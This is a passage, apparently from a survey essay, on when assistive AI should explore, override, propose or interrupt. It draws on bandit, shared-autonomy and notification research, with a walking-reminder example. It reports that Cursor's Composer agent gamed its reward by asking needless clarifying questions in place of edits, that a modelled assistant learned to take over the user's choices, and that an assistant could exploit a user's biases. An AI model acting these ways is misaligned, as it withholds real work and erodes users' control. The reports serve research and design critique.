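With someone who is still learning, the same method can fail permanently. The walker tries one evening walk, it rains, and she now rates evenings below lunchtimes. She asks for lunchtime walks from then on, and the assistant takes her requests as evidence that she likes them best. She gets no new experience of evenings, so neither of them ever discovers the mistake. Chan and colleagues proved that such a pair has a positive probability of getting stuck this way, and that the average loss per round then never falls to zero.

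The assistant can solve this by exploring on the user's behalf, under a fairly weak condition: she must choose the option with the best average result to date more often than any other option. The assistant schedules trials of every option, less and less often over time, and carries out her most frequent choice in between. Her experience of the results corrects her estimates of the options, her choices reveal those estimates to the assistant, and the pair's average regret tends to zero.

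Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people who chose among four options over 50 rounds, earning one point for each success. They trained one assistant for each type of person, and another on the assumption that the person already knew the best option and only occasionally failed to choose it. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant with the right model | Assistant that assumes they already know |
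|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Optimistic estimates with noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

For four of the five types, an assistant that made the wrong assumption was worse than no assistant. The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the right model, which the researchers attributed to their approximate training method. The learner that repeats a choice after a success and switches after a failure does poorly on its own, but it was the easiest to help because each choice shows whether the last result was good. A walking assistant can get that information more directly by asking the user afterwards how the walk went.

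In another version, the assistant had to choose between acting itself and letting the person act. It learned to try the options evenly, then watch what the person chose, then take over and choose the option that seemed best. This strategy earns the most reward in the model because reward depends only on the results, not on who chose the option. In a real app, the assistant would start by picking her walks almost at random, and by the last phase she would no longer pick them at all. Chan and colleagues also leave out everything that carries over from day to day, such as fatigue and habit, and none of their experiments involved real people.

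### Staying close to what the user asked for

Research on shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine steer the same device, has tested ways of correcting people without taking over. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple rule. The assistant estimates the long-run value of every action, discards those too far below the best, and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to what the user asked for. An action a is acceptable if:

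Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) × Q′(best action)

Q′ is the estimated value of an action minus that of the worst action. This α sets how much user error the assistant tolerates. At α = 1 the assistant always obeys the user, and at α = 0 it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. In conservative bandits, α instead limits the losses the assistant may cause.

Suppose a user asks for a lunchtime walk, which the assistant values at 0.6. It values an evening walk at 0.8 and no walk at 0.1. Subtracting the worst value gives 0.5 for the lunchtime walk, 0.7 for the evening walk and 0 for no walk. With α at 0.3, the threshold is 0.49, so the lunchtime walk goes ahead. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 0.56, and the assistant replaces it. A conservative bandit would start from her plan and require evidence before departing from it, but this rule requires no such evidence. If the assistant overrates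 the evening walk, it overrides her because of its own mistake. Reddy and colleagues reduced that risk by training their assistant in simulation first, but a person's daily life is much harder to simulate.

They kept the assistant close to the user's input because people steer by watching what their actions do, and their input gets worse if the machine keeps ignoring it. In a study with 12 people who had to land a simulated spacecraft at a marked site, every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less with the assistant than without it. The assistant alone crashed even less, but it could not see the site, so it succeeded less often than the assistant and a person together. Participants' criticisms were that the assistant was somewhat inconsistent and stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed their descent.

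In that study, Reddy and colleagues let the assistant do whatever it judged best while the player pressed nothing, so they added a key for deliberately doing nothing. A walking assistant needs the same distinction. It can make a suggestion on a day with no plan, but it should treat a planned rest day like any other user-given action.

Later systems give more or less help depending on the situation. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) gives minimal assistance when the robot is far from any goal or obstacle, and more when it is about to collide or arrive. A rival method in the same study often forced people onto a shorter path, which may not have been the one they wanted. A walking assistant could make the same mistake by choosing the most efficient route to 8,000 steps for someone who likes the long way round the park.

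Guessing the user's intention remains the weak point. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) treats the choice of simulated user for training as a central difficulty, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that the wrong model of a person can do harm. People also change their minds halfway through a task, so *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) has the robot communicate its own intention to help the user spot a misunderstanding. *SAPS* (2026) avoids guessing by blending the user's commands directly with the actions of a pretrained robot model. More capable robots still need the user. In a demonstration of *Assistron* (2026), the robot acted alone for over half the time, but the user had to step in at crucial moments.

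A pilot sees a wrong correction at once and can counter it, but the walker may not learn until bedtime that an evening walk was a bad idea. A daily-life assistant therefore has reason to allow much smaller departures from the user's own actions than these robots do.

### Mistakes that no budget covers

Nine successful lunchtime walks can make up for one failed evening, but no number of them can make up for a torn ligament. The assistant has to avoid such serious harm every day, so its chance of avoiding it over a longer period is the daily chances multiplied together. An assistant with a 99.9% chance of causing no serious harm on any one day has only about a 37% chance of causing none over 1,000 days.

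Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, have the learner maximise that product and let it ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They show that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor follows a kind of rule that an algorithm could learn when nothing dangerous was at stake, the learner can become almost as safe as the mentor while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), explains that this guarantee is more demanding than the usual one, which lets total regret keep growing as long as the average falls. Here the total has to shrink towards zero as the time horizon lengthens.

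In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls irreversible mistakes traps and proves a regret bound for a learner that occasionally lets an advisor choose the action. The algorithm is related to Thompson sampling, with an extra routine that decides when to delegate. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions, and the designer has to tune the algorithm in advance for how far ahead it should plan.

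The assumptions about the advisor are stronger still. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the advisor knows both the environment and the reward, while the learner knows neither. The advisor may make errors, but bad actions must be suitably rare. It must also be possible to avoid "corrupt" states, in which the advisor's choices stop being informative, without giving up much reward. The essay concedes that these assumptions are unrealistically strong but argues that some such knowledge is needed. No learner can be sure of choosing well if an action is fatal in one possible world and necessary in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand.

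For the walking assistant, the obvious advisor is the user. She knows about her knee, so the assistant should ask her before it suggests running up stairs. But she may not know whether hard exercise is safe with a new heart medicine. Her agreement wouldn't make it safe, so that question has to go to a doctor. The condition on corruption also fails if months of prompting have taught her to approve whatever the assistant suggests, because her approval then doesn't indicate whether a suggestion is safe.

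### When the user's own plan is the problem

All these methods take the user's plan, choices or judgement as their standard. If her plan is harmful, they can prolong the harm. Suppose she keeps walking at lunchtime on an injured knee and reaches 8,000 steps on 60% of days. Under a reward that counts only successful days, a day of rest scores zero, so the conservative rule lets the assistant suggest rest on only one day in ten. A looser α would permit more rest, but also more useless experiments.

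It is better to correct this in the reward. If the reward includes pain, the average lunchtime walk might be worth only 0.2, which lowers the floor to 0.18. A rest day worth 0.3 is then above the floor and uses no budget. This depends on the assistant finding out about the pain, which a step counter cannot measure. It also doesn't settle what to do when a user knows about the injury and wants to walk anyway. The assistant can tell her about the risk and suggest seeing a physiotherapist, but a low score for her plan does not entitle it to stop her.

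A plan may also be poor because she has never heard of a better one. Suppose the lunchtime walk succeeds on only 20% of days. Each walk adds 0.02 to the budget, and a trial of something unknown can use up 0.18, so it again takes nine walks to cover one trial. That number is always (1 − α)/α, however bad the baseline, so the rule limits trials of unknown actions just as strictly when the plan is poor as when it is good. Once there is some evidence about an alternative, a poor plan is easier to depart from. Here, an alternative that succeeds on at least 18% of days needs no budget.

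The assistant can also tell her about the alternative. If she learns that there is a lit path near her home, she can compare it with her lunchtime walk without a trial. She may still prefer lunchtime, perhaps because she walks with a friend, and the assistant can then rule out ignorance of the path as the reason for her choice.

### Proposing and substituting

An assistant can suggest an evening walk, or it can put the walk in the user's calendar and delete the one at lunchtime. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) compares advising the user with acting on the user's behalf. The assistant infers what the user wants, and which biases affect the user's decisions, from how the user responds to advice. In the paper's model, the user first thinks of an action, then looks at the suggested one, and is more likely to switch the better the suggestion seems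 by comparison.

They tested the idea on simulated users who managed the stock of a small business. Without help, users earned 123.7 on average. The best method that watched the user for a while and then took over earned 165.6. Users who received advice earned 185.5, close to the 187.6 earned by an automatic system that knew the user's true reward. Advice did well largely because users could ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad automatic decision took effect.

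Taking over had advantages when the user's time was scarce. In the stock problem, automation did best when the user made few decisions. In a second problem, planning a day trip, about half the simulated users refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route, even a good one. An assistant that could also change the plan directly avoided these refusals and needed fewer interactions to beat the other methods. De Peuter and Kaski note that this took some control away from the user, and warn that an assistant with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit those biases to weaken that control. The simulated users tended to reject bad advice, and the option to reject advice protects only people who do so.

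Proposing an action also changes what a trial measures, because the success rate then covers only the occasions when the user accepts. Suppose a user works late half the time. Her usual lunchtime walk succeeds on 60% of days, whether or not she works late, while an evening walk succeeds on 90% of days when she is free and 10% of days when she works late. If the assistant booked an evening walk every day, she would succeed on 50% of days. If it only proposes the evening walk, and she walks at lunchtime instead whenever she expects to work late, she succeeds on 90% of the days she accepts and 75% of days overall. An assistant that saw the 90% and began to book evening walks automatically would lower her overall rate from 75% to 50%, because it would no longer be using her knowledge of when she will work late.

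A proposal that she declines takes some of her attention but leaves her lunchtime walk in place, so it uses none of the allowance for failed trials. The assistant should count a proposal that she accepts as a trial, because it can still go badly. This distinction holds only if declining is easy and her own plan stands when she does nothing. If the evening walk takes effect unless she objects in time, the assistant has substituted its choice for hers, even if it calls the message a suggestion.

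An assistant can still legitimately substitute its own action for the user's if the user asked for this in advance. A HabitLab user who chose an intervention that closes the Facebook tab has made the closing part of their own plan. That permission covers only the sites and strictness they agreed to, so the assistant can only propose harsher interventions.

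## Deciding when to say nothing

A suggestion interrupts the walker even if she is free to decline it. Before the assistant works out what to suggest at 11:45, it has to decide whether to suggest anything. For a single moment, that decision depends on one number, if we ignore the burden that builds up over many prompts.

### The threshold for speaking

Suppose an accepted suggestion leaves the user better off than silence by an amount a, and a rejected one leaves her worse off by c. If she accepts with probability p, the expected value of speaking is:

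p × a − (1 − p) × c

Silence is worth zero on this scale, so the assistant should speak only when this value is positive, which means:

p > c / (a + c)

If a useful reminder does three times as much good as an unwanted one does harm, the threshold is 1 / (3 + 1) = 25%. If the walker is in a meeting and an unwanted reminder does six times its usual harm, the threshold rises to 6 / (3 + 6) = 67%.

Horvitz worked out this rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for software in which either the user or the program can start an action. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted the calendar. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants help.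 In the formula above, a is the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user wants help, and c is the difference when the user does not.

Because a measures the gain over silence, a high chance of acceptance is not enough to justify speaking. If the walker already has her shoes on, she may accept the reminder, but a is zero and the threshold is 100%. The threshold also rises if she can easily call up help herself, because she then loses little if the assistant stays quiet. Horvitz pointed out that circumstances change both quantities. Deep concentration on another task makes an unwanted interruption more harmful and raises the threshold, while being in a hurry can make missing help more harmful and lower it.

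LookOut could also ask before acting, which gives two thresholds. Suppose opening the calendar has a value of 3 for a user who wants it and −1 for a user who doesn't. Asking first has a value of 2 for a user who wants the calendar, because they have to answer, and −0.25 for a user who doesn't. The program should then stay silent if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 11%, ask if it is between 11% and 43%, and open the calendar without asking if it is above 43%. Horvitz let users set the two thresholds.

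LookOut also adjusted when it made its offer. Horvitz timed users and found that they spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so the program waited longer when the message was longer.

### Cursor's suggestions

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jain explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. Under this reward, showing a suggestion is better on average than showing nothing only if its chance of being accepted is above 0.25 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

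An older method puts a filter between the model and the user. According to Jain, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's engineers guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the 15% threshold implies that the benefit of an accepted suggestion was nearly six times the harm of a rejected one, compared with three times in Cursor's example.

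Cursor trains the suggestion model itself, using a policy gradient method. The model chooses partly at random, and each update makes choices that earned a positive reward more likely and choices that earned a negative one less likely. The calculation works only on choices that the current version of the model made, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can make the next update. In September 2025, each cycle took between an hour and a half and two hours.

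The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the reduction came almost entirely from suggestions that users would have rejected. Cursor measured this itself, and Jain doesn't give the original acceptance rate or say how large the comparison was. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't show that programmers worked faster or lost their train of thought less often.

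A reward can also make holding back too attractive. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, earned part of its reward from the edits it made. Jackson and colleagues found that it had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. They noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, because the rate of edits would otherwise have dropped steeply. Horvitz's scheme penalizes needless questions, which discourages this kind of evasion.

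### Learning good moments on a phone

A phone assistant that learns separately for each user has far less data than Cursor. *Quick Question* (Ho, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such an assistant could still learn when to interrupt. For five weeks, an app sent 30 people, nearly all students, questions that took a few seconds to answer, such as how noisy it was around them. The app reported the time and the user's location, movement and phone settings to a server, which decided whether to send a question.

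Fifteen participants had a reinforcement learner that adapted from the first day. Its reward was up to 1 point for an answer, −0.1 for an ignored question and −5 for a dismissed one. The other fifteen received questions at random times for three weeks. A supervised classifier trained on their responses then chose when to question them for the last two weeks.

After the study, participants who had noticed a change in the schedule rated that change from 1 (noticeably worse) to 5 (noticeably better). The average was 4.23 for reinforcement learning and 3.45 for supervised learning. These ratings measure how much the timing improved, not how good it was by the end. In weekly surveys about the timing, supervised learning scored about 4.0 out of 5 throughout, while reinforcement learning rose from 3.6 in the first two weeks to 4.0 in the fifth. Reinforcement learning probably scored lower early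 on because it sent more questions while it explored. Its users therefore had more improvement to notice, partly because their timing had started out worse.

The timing got worse for some people. Ratings of the change varied much more in the supervised group. Two participants in that group reported getting more questions while they were studying, and one received far more questions overall once the classifier took over. In the reinforcement-learning group, six people complained that questions came far too often, and five complained that the app interrupted them during videos, games or other phone use.

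The reward explains the complaints about frequency. If users never dismissed a question, sending one would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an answer exceeded 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or 9%. Dismissals were rare. Across both groups, users answered 31.5% of the questions, ignored 65.5% and dismissed 3%. The reinforcement learner therefore sent each user roughly 80 questions a day, and users answered 27% of them on average, compared with 34% for the trained classifier. It did learn to avoid dismissals, which carried the heavy penalty. Its users dismissed 3% of questions, compared with 6% for the classifier's users. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had penalised ignored questions too lightly.

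The same group had first tried the idea in simulation. In *Nurture*, Ho, Koseoglu and colleagues (2018) asked online workers how they would react to a notification in an imagined situation, such as sitting in a shopping mall on a Saturday morning. Two reinforcement-learning methods reached response rates of 89.6% and 93.8%, compared with 77.4% for a supervised classifier. But these rates left out every notification that a worker put off. Real users in the later study had a response rate of 91% on a similar measure, although they ignored almost two thirds of the notifications they received.

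### Coding assistants that speak first

Several recent experiments on AI coding assistants have measured disruption as well as productivity. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students write three small programs, each with a different assistant. One responded only to requests. Another also sent messages and changed code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but used a moving cursor to show where it was working and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

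| Assistant | Average time to interpret a response | Perceived disruption, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to requests only | 34.5 seconds | 1.56 |
| Speaks first | 19.8 seconds | 4.61 |
| Speaks first, with visible activity | 18.7 seconds | 3.78 |

The students understood unprompted help faster but did not finish sooner. They took about 17 minutes per program, with no significant difference between the assistants. The visible activity may have made the interruptions easier to tolerate, but the difference between the two proactive assistants was not significant either.

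The proactive assistants spoke first 398 times. Students engaged with the help 212 times and ignored or missed it 138 times. Pu and colleagues counted the other 48 (12%) as disruptions, in which a student stopped to look and then dismissed or undid what the assistant had done. A learner that counted only those 48 as harmful would probably underestimate the harm, because students rated the proactive assistants two to three points more disruptive than the assistant that waited for requests.

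The assistants did best when they waited for a natural break. For example, students engaged with 67% of the messages that came after they ran their program. Pauses in typing were a poor cue for sending a message. Students said they were often thinking hard then and wanted to try to solve the problem themselves first, whereas Pu and colleagues had assumed that an inactive student had attention to spare.

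*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also used pauses. Its assistant offered suggestions after five seconds of inactivity, but at most every 20 seconds. In a randomised study of 65 students, students completed 12–18% more tasks with proactive assistants than with an ordinary chat assistant. Part of that gain may have come from access to the student's code, which the ordinary assistant could not see. Another version waited only five seconds between suggestions and showed five at a time instead of three. Students were half as likely to prefer it to the ordinary assistant, although it still made them more productive. It also lacked some guiding prompts, so the frequency may not be the only reason.

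In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers working on their own projects for five days. An assistant in their code editor offered to help improve the code. The developers opened 52% of the offers that came after a commit, when a developer records a finished piece of work. The assistant also made an offer whenever a developer declined one of its edits, assuming the developer still needed help. Developers opened only 31% of those offers and dismissed 62%, and one said these offers felt "like advertisement".

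Two thirds of the developers said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster. On average, developers responded to code in 45 seconds when the assistant had started the chat and in 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. But Kuo and colleagues did not randomise who started the chat, and developers may have started chats about harder problems than the assistant did. The field study is therefore better evidence about when developers are receptive than about how much time the assistant saves.

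Whether an assistant should make an offer that 31% of people open depends on how disruptive an interruption is. It should at Cursor's illustrative threshold of 25%, but not at a threshold of 40%. A designer can use acceptance records to estimate p, the probability that a user accepts, but not c, the burden of an interruption. Estimating c requires measuring disruption or asking the user, for instance, whether she would put up with three unwanted reminders for each useful one.

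### What a dismissal means

When the walker swipes a reminder away, the assistant's log records the same swipe whether she is in a meeting, dislikes the message, or doesn't want to walk at lunchtime at all. The assistant should try again later in the first case, change the message in the second, and stop suggesting lunchtime walks in the third.

People in the phone study had all these kinds of reasons. Eight told Ho and colleagues that they had dismissed questions because the timing was bad, and four because a question was too hard. Another user did not want questions about his diet because they made him self-conscious. In interviews before their field study, Kuo and colleagues likewise found that developers often rejected a suggestion because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of it.

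An assistant that treats every dismissal as a rejection of the activity itself could stop suggesting lunchtime walks because the user dismissed them during a week of meetings. It could instead replace the ordinary dismiss button with two options, "not now" and "not this". This adds little effort for the user, whereas a separate question afterwards would be another interruption.

Acceptance is also ambiguous. On phone questions that asked whether the user was available at that moment, 54% of the answers in the supervised group were yes, compared with 73% in the reinforcement-learning group, so people often respond at moments that don't suit them. Users can also approve of help that does them no good, which makes approval risky to use as a reward.

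### What silence hides

The assistant gets feedback when the walker dismisses a reminder, but if it sends nothing, it doesn't find out whether the walker would have welcomed one. With Cursor's simplified reward, for example, silence always earns zero. Each update multiplies the influence of a choice by the reward it earned, so silent moments do not change the model.

Dismissals can correct an estimate that is too high, but a silent assistant gets no responses that could correct one that is too low. A greedy learner can therefore get stuck on silence, just as it can on a mediocre prompt. Suppose the walker would accept 40% of lunchtime reminders and the threshold for sending one is 25%. The assistant starts with an estimate of 50%, as if it had already seen one acceptance and one dismissal. Three dismissals in a row lower the estimate to 1 in 5, or 20%, and an assistant that follows its estimate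 then stops sending the reminder for good. About 22% (0.6³) of users like her would dismiss the first three reminders, even though the reminder is worth sending to all of them. Thompson sampling would still send it about 32% of the time after those three dismissals, and about 4% of the time after ten in a row.

Horvitz found a way for LookOut to learn when help would be relevant without interrupting the user. If a user opened the calendar herself soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as one where help would have been relevant. In its manual mode, it could also put a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, and the user could look at the proposal or ignore it. Such signals cover only the help that people think to look for, which excludes a reminder for a walk the user has forgotten.

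Another approach is to stay silent at random and measure the outcome either way. Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback* with 679 smokers and vapers who were preparing to quit. Participants had up to five sessions with a chatbot, which gave them activities such as imagining their future selves. Between sessions, each person had a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach. At the next session, everyone who returned rated the effort they had put in, whether or not they had received a message. An experiment that randomises each participant repeatedly is called a micro-randomised trial.

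A message had almost no detectable effect on effort at the next session. But people who had received one at some earlier point reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more effort than those who had not. They also rated themselves more likely to have returned if the programme had been unpaid, by a slightly smaller margin. Albers and colleagues describe this as higher retention, but attendance barely differed. After the first session, 87% of those who received a message came back, compared with 86% of those who did not. Payment for attending may have hidden a difference. The delayed effect on effort matters for the threshold rule, because an assistant that evaluated each message by the next response would have estimated that messages had almost no benefit.

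The researchers then fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the data. It sorted people into 12 states according to how important they found preparing to quit, how confident they were, and how much they valued human feedback. The model favoured sending a message in all but two states. People in those two states considered preparation very important, but either had little confidence or did not much value human feedback.

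In a simulation of 100 steps, average effort was 6.32 out of 10 with no messages, 6.97 with a message every time, and 7.08 when the coach stayed silent in those two states. The gain from silence is small and comes from the same model that picked out the states, so confirming it would take a new trial. The simulation also suggested that coaches could leave out about half the messages without a large drop in effort.

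An assistant that reminds a user to walk could skip some reminders at random and compare her steps on days with and without them. She might miss a walk on a day without one, but skipping reminders would not interrupt her.

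## What repeated prompts cost: habituation and burden

The threshold rule for speaking is based only on each reminder's immediate effect and leaves out its effect on later reminders. Suppose a reminder gets the walker to take 50 more steps today but reduces the effect of each of the next ten reminders by eight steps. At five reminders a day, she loses 80 steps within two days, for a net loss of 30. An assistant that maximises the next reward still sends the reminder, and then sends the following one too, because it is worth less but still more than silence.

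Habituation weakens only the reminder itself, whereas a user who is burdened by the app may walk less even when it sends nothing. A learner that ignores burden sends too many reminders. If it mistakes habituation for a lasting lack of effect, it may also drop a message that would have worked again after a break.

### Why more data does not cure over-sending

Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, designed a bandit for HeartSteps and tested it on simulated users who tire of the app. The learner tries to keep sedentary time low, and the simulator calculates that time as follows:

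sedentary time = 10 − 0.4·W − 0.4·H − A·(0.2 + 0.2·W + 0.2·H) + τ·D + noise

W stands for the weather, H for the user's recent exercise habits and D for disengagement from the app. A is 1 if the assistant sends a suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. The constant τ sets how much sedentary time each unit of disengagement adds. Suggestions raise disengagement, which otherwise fades:

next D = 0.4·D + 0.2·D·A + 0.4·A + noise

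In average weather and with average habits (W and H both zero), a suggestion immediately reduces sedentary time by 0.2 units. If disengagement starts at zero and no other suggestion follows, the suggestion also adds 0.4 to disengagement at the next decision, 0.16 at the one after, then 0.064, and so on, for a total of about 0.67. This disengagement later adds about 0.67·τ units of sedentary time. For a tolerant user with τ = 0.2, the later increase is 0.13 units, so the suggestion is worth sending. For a sensitive user with τ = 0.8, it is 0.53 units, more than two and a half times the immediate reduction.

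The bandit does not account for this harm, even though it observes disengagement at every decision. It can learn that disengaged users sit more. But it chooses an action by comparing sending a suggestion with staying silent in the current situation, and current disengagement adds the same sedentary time to both options, so it does not affect the choice. The bandit never links a suggestion to the higher disengagement at the next decision, because it assumes that its actions do not affect later situations.

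Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 users at each of five values of τ. The bandit learned nearly the same policy for all of them, sending a suggestion about 60% of the time in average conditions. The errors they report imply that the best policy for the most sensitive users would send one about 40% of the time when disengagement is zero and 34% when it is one. Even these rates are higher than the delayed burden alone would justify, because the researchers required every policy to stay partly random. They did so because predictable prompts may habituate people faster, but their simulated users do not habituate, so the experiment doesn't test that idea.

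With more data, the bandit converged on the wrong policy. Between 200 and 500 decisions, its estimates varied less from user to user, but its performance stayed about as far from the best policy's. Among the most sensitive users, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's general tendency to send prompts contained the correct value for 33% of users after 200 decisions and 7% after 500.

Lei and colleagues call the end point a myopic equilibrium, meaning a policy that looks best under the conditions it has created. Past suggestions have made these users sit more, whether or not they receive a new one, but each new suggestion still immediately reduces sitting by 0.2 units. The immediate results therefore would not lead the bandit to change its policy. A micro-randomised trial that measured only the time just after each suggestion would also miss the overall increase in sitting. The researchers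 conjecture that the bandit always converges to such an equilibrium, which their simulations support but they did not prove.

### Letting a message rest

Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, built a simulator that tracks habituation and disengagement separately. At each step, the assistant can stay silent, send a generic message, or send one tailored to a stressed or an unstressed user. Habituation h runs from 0 to 1:

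- after any message, next h = h + 0.05, up to a maximum of 1;
- after silence, next h = 0.9·h.

A message tailored to the user's actual state adds 200 × (1 − h) steps, using the new value of h. A generic message adds 50 × (1 − h), and a message tailored to the wrong state adds nothing.

These rules determine how often the assistant should send messages. The table shows the long-run reward of different schedules if every message fits the user's state.

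| Schedule | Habituation just after a message | Extra steps per message | Extra steps per 10 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every opportunity | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Every second | 0.50 | 100 | 500 |
| Every third | 0.26 | 147 | 491 |
| Every fifth | 0.15 | 171 | 342 |

An assistant that considers only the next reward picks the worst schedule, sending at every opportunity, because a fitting message never brings less immediate reward than silence. If the user starts with no habituation, the first 20 messages add 1,900 steps and the next 30 add none. Sending at every second opportunity would add about 3,300 steps over the same 50 opportunities. Sending at every third is nearly as good in the long run and interrupts the user a third less often.

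After 30 messages in a row have had no effect, a learner that assumes fixed effects can make the opposite mistake and treat the message as useless. Yet if it sent nothing ten times in a row, habituation would fall to 0.35, and the next message would again add about 120 steps.

Yonatan Mintz and colleagues developed ROGUE ("Reducing or Gaining Unknown Efficacy") bandits for this situation. In a ROGUE bandit, an action's reward depends on a dosage that changes over time and that the learner cannot observe directly. An action can lose its effect with use and regain it with rest. No single action is always best, so the learner's regret has to be measured against the best schedule of actions.

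The best schedule for the walker depends on what she has habituated to. If she is tired of one sentence, the assistant can rotate several messages so that each goes unused for a while. If she is tired of notifications in general, new wording won't help, and they will regain their effect only if the assistant pauses them. Karine and colleagues assume habituation to notifications in general, since every message in their simulator raises the same habituation level.

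### Three wrong messages

Disengagement follows different rules in this simulator. It also runs from 0 to 1, and when it reaches 1 the user leaves and the episode ends:

- after a message tailored to the wrong state, next d = d + 0.4, up to a maximum of 1;
- after a generic or correctly tailored message, next d = 0.9·d;
- after silence, d stays the same.

If disengagement starts at zero, consecutive wrong messages raise it to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1, at which point the user is lost. After two wrong messages, the assistant must send three good ones before it can make another mistake without losing the user. The three good messages lower disengagement to 0.8 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.58, and another mistake raises it to 0.98. The assistant can't detect rising disengagement from step counts, because disengagement doesn't affect steps until the user is gone.

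The number three comes from the simulator's settings, not from measurements of real users. If a wrong message added 0.2 instead of 0.4, the user would tolerate four in a row and leave at the fifth. The rule that silence never calms an annoyed user is also doubtful. Under this rule, the only way to lower disengagement is to send more messages, which a real user who is already irritated might not want at all.

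Karine and colleagues found that an assistant can do better by taking its uncertainty into account, a result that depends less on the exact numbers. They gave learners an imperfect stress detector, which reported either only its best guess or its estimated probability that the user was stressed. When the guess was wrong 17% of the time, learners given the probability achieved over 500 more steps per episode than those given only the guess. A learner with perfect information achieved about 3,000 in total. Learners given the probability mostly stayed silent when it was close to 50%, while the others sent more tailored messages in doubtful cases and lost more users. When the detector was wrong 41% of the time, the difference disappeared.

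### What HeartSteps found

The first HeartSteps trial (V1) gave 37 healthy but sedentary adults an activity tracker and an app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a 30% chance of sending a suggestion, which comes to about 63 over the trial for someone who was always available. Because the trial was micro-randomised, the researchers could estimate the effect of a suggestion by comparing step counts over the next 30 minutes with and without one.

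*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports strong evidence from the trial that suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. The suggestions may not have caused this decline, because the novelty of the tracker and the app wore off over the same weeks. A second, more specific finding is that when someone had recently received many suggestions, the next one appeared to have a smaller immediate effect, which fits habituation, and later activity was lower, which fits burden.

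Liao and colleagues built this into a learning algorithm for HeartSteps V2, a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm summarises a user's recent suggestions in one number, the dosage X:

next X = 0.95·X + 1, if the user has received any suggestion since the last decision

next X = 0.95·X, if not

Dosage starts at zero. It climbs towards 20 with a suggestion at every decision, and averages about 4 with one a day. Without any new suggestions, it halves in just under three days. Dosage includes both the walking suggestions that the algorithm controls and messages from another part of the app that tell users to get up after sitting for a long time, because users have to put up with both.

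The researchers chose the factor of 0.95 partly by judgement. They tried various values on the V1 data and found that dosage significantly changed the effect of suggestions when the factor was fairly large.

### Charging a suggestion for its delayed cost

A plain bandit would send a suggestion if its expected immediate effect was above zero. HeartSteps V2 sends one only if the effect is above η(X), an estimate of how much future reward the suggestion will cost at the current dosage:

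η(X) = γ × (future reward after silence − future reward after a suggestion)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. To calculate the two future rewards, the algorithm uses a simplified model in which its actions change only the dosage. The model treats location, weather and everything else as independent draws from the situations the user has been in so far, so the algorithm has very little to learn about the future.

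At each decision, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the user is available. It sends nothing if, for example, the phone's sensors indicate that she may be driving.
2. It calculates the probability that the immediate effect exceeds η(X), given the data so far.
3. It moves that probability up to 10% if it is lower, or down to 80% if it is higher.
4. It sends a suggestion with the resulting probability.
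5. At night, it updates its estimates of the immediate effect and the delayed cost.

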